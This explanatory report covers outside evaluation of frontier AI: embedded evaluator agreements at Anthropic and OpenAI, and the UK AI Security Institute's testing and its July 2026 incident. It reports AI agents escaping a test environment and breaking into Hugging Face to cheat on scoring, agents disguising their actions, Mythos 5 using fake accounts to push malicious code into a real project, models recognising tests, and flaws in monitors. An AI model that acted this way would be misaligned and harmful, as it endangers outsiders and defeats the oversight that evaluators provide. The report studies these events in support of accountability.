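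Better tests narrow the gap but do not close it. UK AISI made its test environment so realistic that models could no longer reliably distinguish ordinary tasks in it from real use. When asked, they could still recognise alignment tests from the task itself. Anthropic has checked its methods by training models to sabotage the company and then auditing them. Although these models were overt saboteurs, scores alone did not distinguish some of them from models that were merely unreliable, so staff still had to read transcripts. Seth and Sankarapu would revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence, which is harder than catching overt saboteurs.

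Apollo has moved towards Seth and Sankarapu's position. In a joint article, Apollo and AVERI urged evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and distorts any test that relies only on a model's inputs and outputs. They asked developers to give outside evaluators the same access as internal ones, including tools that suppress evaluation awareness.

Even that access would come too late if outsiders saw only the finished model. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reported Apollo chief executive Marius Hobbhahn's argument that a capable misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal testing. By September, Apollo Research was calling for evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees.

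## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer and has access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and by mid-November both had reached agreements with some. Earlier outside testers usually saw a model only shortly before its release. An embedded evaluator can also study how the company trained the model, how staff use unreleased models, and what has gone wrong. But the company owns the offices, the data and the equipment, so the evaluator's discretion depends heavily on the terms of access.

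### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how a program would score their exercises so that they could cheat.

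The investigators had to answer seven questions about events between dates that OpenAI set. Earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that the team could not query the main model involved.

OpenAI first planned for two days on site, then invited the team back twice after the team pointed out gaps in the data. The last visit corrected at least one misunderstanding. The team had thought "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, was a stage of a project, and learned only then that it was an agent's name. Some of the evidence was also unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale.

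OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. The team states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it, but readers can't check this.

In the same weeks, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes. The terms were more restrictive than in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary,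 and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

### The September promises

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced his company would follow Anthropic in expanding outside evaluators' access, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. He promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

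Later that month, President Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no rules for how the evaluations should work, Reuters reported in October. So companies and evaluators had to negotiate the rules.

The evaluators had published some demands by then. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access. Apollo was calling for employee-level access, including to all relevant data and records, so that an evaluation would still work if a developer tried to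 hide unfavourable information, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. As Reuters reported, the company is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public.
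- Those in the highest tier have access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

METR is in the highest tier. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. This is a clear improvement for METR over early 2026, when Anthropic could have blocked its reviews of the company's risk reports.

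METR can dispute a redaction publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Readers then learn that the two disagree but cannot judge who is right. The threat of a public complaint may still make Anthropic more careful about what it removes, especially if METR complains rarely.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Secrecy is easier to justify there than in most fields, because a detailed finding could help someone make a weapon. But the approval rule also covers a finding that Anthropic reasoned badly, which would not help anyone do that. Anthropic says it keeps approval rights over new evaluators' findings while they learn how its models operate and the two sides establish a working relationship. That explanation fits SecureBio poorly, because it had already published a pilot review of the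 previous report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement has its own scope and terms.

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate subversion, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as a model undermining the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes at length, lists four claims for Apollo to assess:

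1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The first three are claims that something is absent, which Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests cannot support, but Apollo will also have training data and records to work from. The third claim depends partly on the fourth, since a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if nobody could have detected the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo plans one report on training and another on the other three claims, and each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

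Apollo can examine relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the claims, models and periods agreed with OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. But an unfavourable record may also contain trade secrets, and if OpenAI withheld it, Apollo would find it hard to tell which was the reason.

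Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough, under terms set out in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can ask for more, and Transluce will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.

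METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was still under discussion in November.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. The agreement includes no criteria for judging OpenAI, so the work is closer to consulting than to an audit. thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work.

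The table shows who makes each decision in the three arrangements with the most detailed published terms.

| Decision | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | METR chooses its methods and criteria; Anthropic excludes three kinds of information | Both agree on the claims, models and periods | Both agree on a review of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Evidence | METR chooses from roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can see | Apollo chooses from what OpenAI supplies | Transluce can request more, and OpenAI decides |
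| Conclusion | METR | Apollo | Transluce |
| Disclosure | METR, subject to redactions that it can dispute publicly | Apollo, subject to redactions whose effect it can explain | Transluce, subject to redactions and the ban on results about internal-only models |

In all three cases the evaluator controls the conclusion, which is the minimum for calling it independent. The companies differ much more in the access to evidence they give. Researchers at the AI safety group Nightingale think the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo would then have to do something like disclaim an opinion, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6. This time it has the right to explain publicly which limits stopped it, so a report with no conclusion could embarrass OpenAI.

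### What employees may tell an evaluator

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield tells an embedded evaluator that the cyberattack test run whose logs are missing went badly. Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator would need Larkfield's confirmation or independent proof, such as a surviving copy of the logs, to publish this. If Larkfield refused to confirm it, the evaluator could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

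Some rule of this kind is reasonable, because an engineer can be mistaken or repeat a rumour. But a financial auditor can't rely on management's word alone, whereas under Apollo's terms a statement from the company is enough to make an employee's account publishable, though Apollo still decides how far to believe it.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report that a manager had hidden a bad result would therefore have to do so with the company's knowledge. METR's proposal for private interviews would avoid this.

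Recent dismissals make the problem more serious. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason the company gave him was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any intellectual property.

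OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI has also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may now tell evaluators less. A list of approved contacts could help a little, because the people on it know they are allowed to talk.

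### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics of the November agreements say they fall well short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve assessors' staff and set different terms for each organisation. Korbak has his own dispute with OpenAI, and Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued the company.

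OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. The company adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

The critics are right about access, and Transluce acknowledges in its announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has abandoned the promise or is working towards it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model, but they have not settled the details.

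None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a more basic gap that thezvi points out. Apollo might find no subversion even if OpenAI had skipped tests it promised to run. A compliance review like the one Homewood and colleagues propose would need far less access to models but much more access to internal records of who decided what.

### Control over what the public reads

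Two people familiar with the negotiations over publication told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict editorial control, despite their chief executives' promises. One of them said that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic replied that Reuters's report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was seeking only the right to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

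Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. The fear is reasonable, since METR works with both companies. But the same information can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk.

Between August 12 and October 29, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its report of November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

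Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted passages include METR's analysis of what might slow progress. METR's statement that it saw no major obstacle over the next 12 months rests on that analysis, and METR had little confidence in the statement.

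Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious for anyone worried about the pace of AI. But it is a better reason to withhold the causes of the speed-up than its size, and the redactions also limited how precisely METR could report its estimates.

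Anthropic's redactions did not stop METR from publishing its view that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish describes this work as separate from the new embedded evaluations, so it does not directly test the terms of those evaluations.

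Anthropic had earlier published a report that estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's comparable figure was 1.9, and METR explained that the difference came from including models that Anthropic had not yet released. Transluce's terms at OpenAI banned discussion of internal models, so an evaluator working under them could have made the same discovery but could not have published it.

### Money, credits and further invitations

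METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free access to their models. During the Hugging Face investigation, it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Transluce is also working unpaid at OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Neither group receives the kind of fee that made Gujarat's pollution auditors lenient.

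METR also depends on good working relationships with companies, as Wijk and colleagues disclosed in a footnote. They knew while writing that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Few auditors are so candid about pressure on their work. Their openness makes the report easier to trust, but it also gives readers a reason for doubt, since they can't see which sentences the pressure changed.

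A fee from a central pool would not solve this problem, because METR needs OpenAI's permission to enter. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, similarly told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A legal right of entry would remove much of the pressure.

Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty raises a more familiar conflict of interest. In September Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, with the terms still to be settled. Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which the newsletter Newsroom Test lists as a member of Anthropic's partner network. Channel Dive reports that the network rewards firms for winning joint customers and pays them separately for bringing in new business. Accenture could therefore lose income if Faculty published a finding that put customers off Claude.

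Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, has said that independence is critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. His staff may well act on that, but the experiments on auditors' bias suggest that good intentions do little to prevent it, and the EU's rules for platform auditors prohibit some commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic and Faculty could reduce the concern by disclosing what Accenture earns from the partnership and letting Faculty publish without approval.

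### Whether six people are enough

Security professionals disagreed about METR's team at Anthropic in comments to Global Security Mag. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and he replied that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners who follow processes established over decades. He said six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would miss things. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week, because companies rarely give outsiders such access voluntarily.

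The Hugging Face investigation supports Krell's concern about volume. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. To read them all in six days, three people would each have had to finish about 72 a day. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output, Greenblatt later wrote, was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. They had to decide which of the agents' findings to check themselves. A larger team would have helped, but it probably couldn't have read everything either.

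Whether six people are enough depends on what they have to cover. Apollo's team at OpenAI will have up to 24 person-months for four claims, six times what the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case took for one argument. METR also has six people at Anthropic, but they have much more to cover. Critics who want OpenAI to widen its assessments should therefore also want larger teams, because otherwise the evaluators will examine each subject less thoroughly. Companies may resist larger teams because each additional evaluator could leak information. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would stretch a small pool of specialists further.

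### What deeper access is worth

Evaluators and companies argue mostly about access, but Goyal and colleagues point out that an auditor also needs data and computing power. They measured how far each one helps in three simulated audits:

- In the fairness audit, the auditor estimates the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups.
- In the manipulation audit, the auditor has to detect when a developer passes off a model's response to one input as its response to another.
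- In the lie-detection audit, the auditor decides whether a language model's answer is a lie.

The auditor in each case was a small neural network that the researchers trained for the task. They varied how much of the model's internal activity the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and its size, which they used as a measure of computing power. They then looked for combinations that performed equally well. If an auditor with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and few queries, access and queries can substitute for each other.

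How much access helped depended on the task. Data and computing power mattered more than access in testing for fairness, but access was decisive in testing for manipulation. In detecting lies, seeing one layer of the model's internal activity helped the auditor a great deal, and seeing more layers added little. Deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie the auditor had not trained on, but more computing power did.

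Evaluators can use these results when negotiating access. If OpenAI refused Transluce access to a model's internal activity, Transluce could ask for more queries instead, and an audit of bias might be almost as good. More queries would be a poor substitute if the worry was that someone had tampered with the evidence, as the agents did in the Hugging Face case.

The exchange rates themselves won't carry over to a frontier developer. The fairness and manipulation audits used small classifiers that the researchers had built, and the lie-detection audit used four language models with at most 72 billion parameters. A better-designed auditor might also do more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending the method to documents and logs, but they did not test this, so their results don't measure how much Apollo loses when it can't read OpenAI's Slack.

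## Government testing: the UK AI Security Institute

The British government also needs a developer's permission before it can test an unreleased model. Its testers work for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which then prime minister Rishi Sunak set up in 2023. By May 2026 it had £360 million of public money and about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies like AISI conduct the most critical evaluations.

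### Powers and remit

No act of Parliament created AISI or defines its powers. In January 2025 the government promised to put it on a statutory footing, but only to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that Britain still had no dedicated AI law in August 2026. AISI sees models early only because developers have agreed to show them, and nobody has to act on its findings. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements.

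A minister can change AISI's remit in a speech, without a vote in Parliament. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and gave it a team on criminal misuse. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle insisted that the work would not change, but the announcement put bias, the subject of New York's hiring audits, outside AISI's focus.

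In September 2026 developers showed how easily they could withhold access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting AISI test it beforehand, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Three weeks later the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. By October AISI was testing the latest generation again. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident the testing would continue, but warned that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

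Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after AISI had published an embarrassing report about Mythos 5. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the new model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House request makes a general restriction on foreign organisations a more plausible explanation than retaliation. But AISI, like METR, depends on developers' goodwill and has to consider how they might react to a critical report.

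### Who can question it

AISI answers first to a minister, but outsiders may struggle to tell which department runs it. Its website lists it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In September the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan at the Cabinet Office and a newly named business and science department, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson answered press questions about AISI's access to Mythos 5.1.

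Parliament's committees can demand explanations and sometimes receive them, as with de Zoete's letter about Mythos 5.1. The National Audit Office checks departments' accounts and can examine whether they spend money well, but the law bars it from questioning the merits of government policy. It could examine whether the £360 million was good value, but it is less suited to judging whether a model test was rigorous.

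Courts can overturn a public body's decision if it is unlawful, irrational or procedurally unfair. They would have little to overturn in AISI's case, because it grants no licences and imposes no penalties. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can request information that a government department holds. The act's exemptions for trade secrets, information given in confidence and national security could cover much of what developers tell AISI.

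### One evaluation, from threat to wording

In October 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's test of whether eight models would launch a supply-chain attack on outsiders during a permitted hacking exercise. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker hides malicious code in software that other people use. The researchers chose this threat because a model had carried out such an attack in July, during one of AISI's own tests.

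An automated process wrote 100 scenarios, each giving the tested model a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts to reach it. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the results of the tested model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers recorded how far each run went through five stages, from researching an outside party to trying to deliver malicious code.

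| Model | Runs | Runs that tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

AISI set no pass mark, so how serious a model's result looks depends largely on which stage is counted. Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of runs but created a fake identity in 27%, and it might have gone further if 153 of its 200 runs had not ended early because they ran out of memory. The report says that most models "sometimes" attempted delivery. Six of the eight did, but one of those, Mythos 5.1, did so in only a single run (0.3%).

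Like Apollo's clean runs, the zeros don't show that the true rate is zero. The rate for Opus 5.5 in such scenarios is probably below 1% if all 300 runs were independent, or below 3% if only the 100 different scenarios count as independent tests.

Järviniemi and colleagues decline to credit the newer Claude models with better alignment, because those models also much more often raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. The researchers therefore left Astra out of their main analysis of the July incident, but kept it in the table because its attacks broke the limits of its task even if the victims were imaginary. That is a fair reason to count the attacks as disobedience, though they are weaker evidence that Astra would attack a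 real person.

AISI also words its reports cautiously when it finds no problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported "no confirmed instances" of four models sabotaging safety research. In an earlier account of related tests, AISI warned that its method could miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

The most contestable term the researchers applied to Mythos 5 is "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 arguments that models had given for thinking a real target was part of the exercise, and judged all of them invalid. One argument was that the target's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files too. Mythos 5 used these invalid arguments more than any other model tested, and they always supported carrying on. The researchers concluded that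 Mythos 5 "likely" reasons towards whatever lets it finish the task. They acknowledged that their evidence about the cause is indirect, because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

AISI removed names, the exercise's codename and parts of the transcripts from the published report. It had agreed with Anthropic that a small number of researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive information. Leaving out names protects the people the model targeted, and hiding the codename probably helps keep details of the exercise from future models. Because the researchers chose the published excerpts for clarity, readers have to trust their selection.

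AISI often discloses much less. By January 2026 it had tested 22 models without naming them and published detailed evaluations of two, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. When reporters watched its staff get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, their newspaper agreed not to name it. Naming the chatbot could have helped someone repeat the attack, but without the name, customers don't know which chatbot to avoid.

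### The decision to allow internet access

In July 2026 AISI tested seven models in 122 runs of hacking exercises on simulated networks. In ten of them, a model acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

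AISI had deliberately connected the models to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, gives two reasons for the connection: the models needed to download tools, and a capable human attacker would also have internet access. A list of approved websites could have met the first need. The second reason is a better argument for open access, because restrictions might make a model look less dangerous than it is. But open access also gives the model an opportunity to harm people outside the test.

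AISI had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It could have applied the finer network controls that it already used in all its other evaluations. It also had no monitoring designed to watch these runs in real time. The models' unsanctioned actions began on July 25, but general security monitoring detected suspicious traffic only on July 28.

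AISI also added to the risk by not telling the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. In some runs, it added further risk by setting up the task wrongly, so that the model believed there was no permitted way to solve it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time but no longer is. Several developers had similar incidents, so AISI can partly defend the access as common practice. But a university researcher whose experiment might deceive strangers would normally need an ethics committee's approval, and AISI's report mentions no comparable outside check.

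### AISI investigates itself

AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It published its first report a week later, after telling GitHub, which hosts the software project, and helping it notify the users involved. AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better-designed tests. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated October 1, that it had made these changes and could resume most testing. The National Cyber Security Centre, another government body, supported the work, but AISI both set the conditions and announced that it had met them.

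The August report is open about the mistake, but AISI's public summary does not say who judged the risk acceptable or when anyone last reviewed that judgement. The summary also calls the event "a controlled evaluation", which is too favourable a description because the model reached strangers during the test.

The October investigation is mostly about the model. A shorter account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), treats alignment as a further dimension of the incident, separate from AISI's work on security. That division is reasonable, but it means the most detailed analysis is of Anthropic's model rather than AISI's decisions.

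One experiment is relevant to both. The researchers took the running summary of its work that Mythos 5 had relied on and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue in a simulation. When asked, it usually answered, after about four additions, that an attack would do harm and was outside the rules. When allowed to continue with all 16, it carried on with the attack, or with preparing one, in every run. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it carried on in 3 runs out of 25.

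Järviniemi and colleagues rightly present those three runs as a worrying sign about the model. But the attack stopped in the other 22, and AISI had given no such instruction in July. This suggests that a plain prohibition might have prevented the worst of the incident, although the comparison is imperfect because the instruction came on top of 16 clarifications that the model did not have then.

The result also depends on what the models are asked. Six of the seven models often carried on with the attack in situations where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their behaviour.

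Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day, October 23. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Both organisations therefore found Mythos 5 unusually aggressive. According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026), they differed over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests, a question AISI left open.

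Both investigators had a stake in the outcome, since blaming the model would favour AISI and blaming the test would favour Anthropic. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely when the incident became public in August. In October, Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour at once, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic found, in a similar incident of its own, that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour. Both statements may be true, since they concern different incidents.

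Because these interests are opposed, the points on which the two reports agree are more believable. This agreement is a weaker check on AISI's own decisions, because AISI knows far more about them than Anthropic does. AISI therefore asked METR for an independent review and is giving it the transcripts. In August, AISI and METR were still deciding what the review would cover. METR will check a government body much as it checks companies, using the access that the body grants.

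### The American and European counterparts

The Biden administration created a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept its voluntary testing and directed it towards foreign AI systems and national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also asked CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so it has to both assess American companies and defend their interests abroad.

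CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, far less than AISI's £360 million (about $480 million), though the two figures may cover different periods. In October 2026 AISI named a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" among its partners, which may be CAISI under another new name.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the other two lack. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

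| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it gets access | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreement | Agreement or legal demand |
| If a developer refuses | It can't test before release | It can't test before release | The Commission can impose a fine |
| Who can change its remit | A minister | The commerce secretary | EU lawmakers, for its legal powers |
| What its findings can lead to | Advice | Advice | Orders and fines that a court can review |

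The last row matters for accountability as well as power. A developer can challenge a Commission fine before the EU's Court of Justice, where the Commission must defend its reasoning and the court can cancel or change the fine. No one has a similar reason to take AISI to court over advice. Giving AISI power over developers would therefore also give developers a way to challenge its judgement.

### Does public status make the judgement more answerable?

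The July incident provides good evidence that it does. AISI published a damaging account of its own conduct within a week, stopped its riskiest tests and changed its practice. It has no client fees to lose, and its director had to explain the missing access to Mythos 5.1 to a committee chair. Voters can remove the government that runs it. A private evaluator that let a client's model attack strangers might have to negotiate with that client over what to publish, and no committee would routinely expect an explanation from it.

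The opposing case rests on what the people entitled to ask questions have raised. On September 4, a month after AISI's disclosure, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan. In the letter, published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, about reporting requirements for such incidents and about whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She did not mention the test that AISI had let go wrong. De Zoete's letter, as reported, was about which models AISI could test, not how it tested them.

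Ministers also have mixed motives. When the government renamed AISI in 2025, it used the same announcement to publicise an agreement with Anthropic to help grow the British economy. The government was therefore seeking economic benefits from a company that its own institute tests. This is a weaker conflict of interest than taking a fee from the company, but a minister who wants investment still has a reason to prefer findings that attract little attention.

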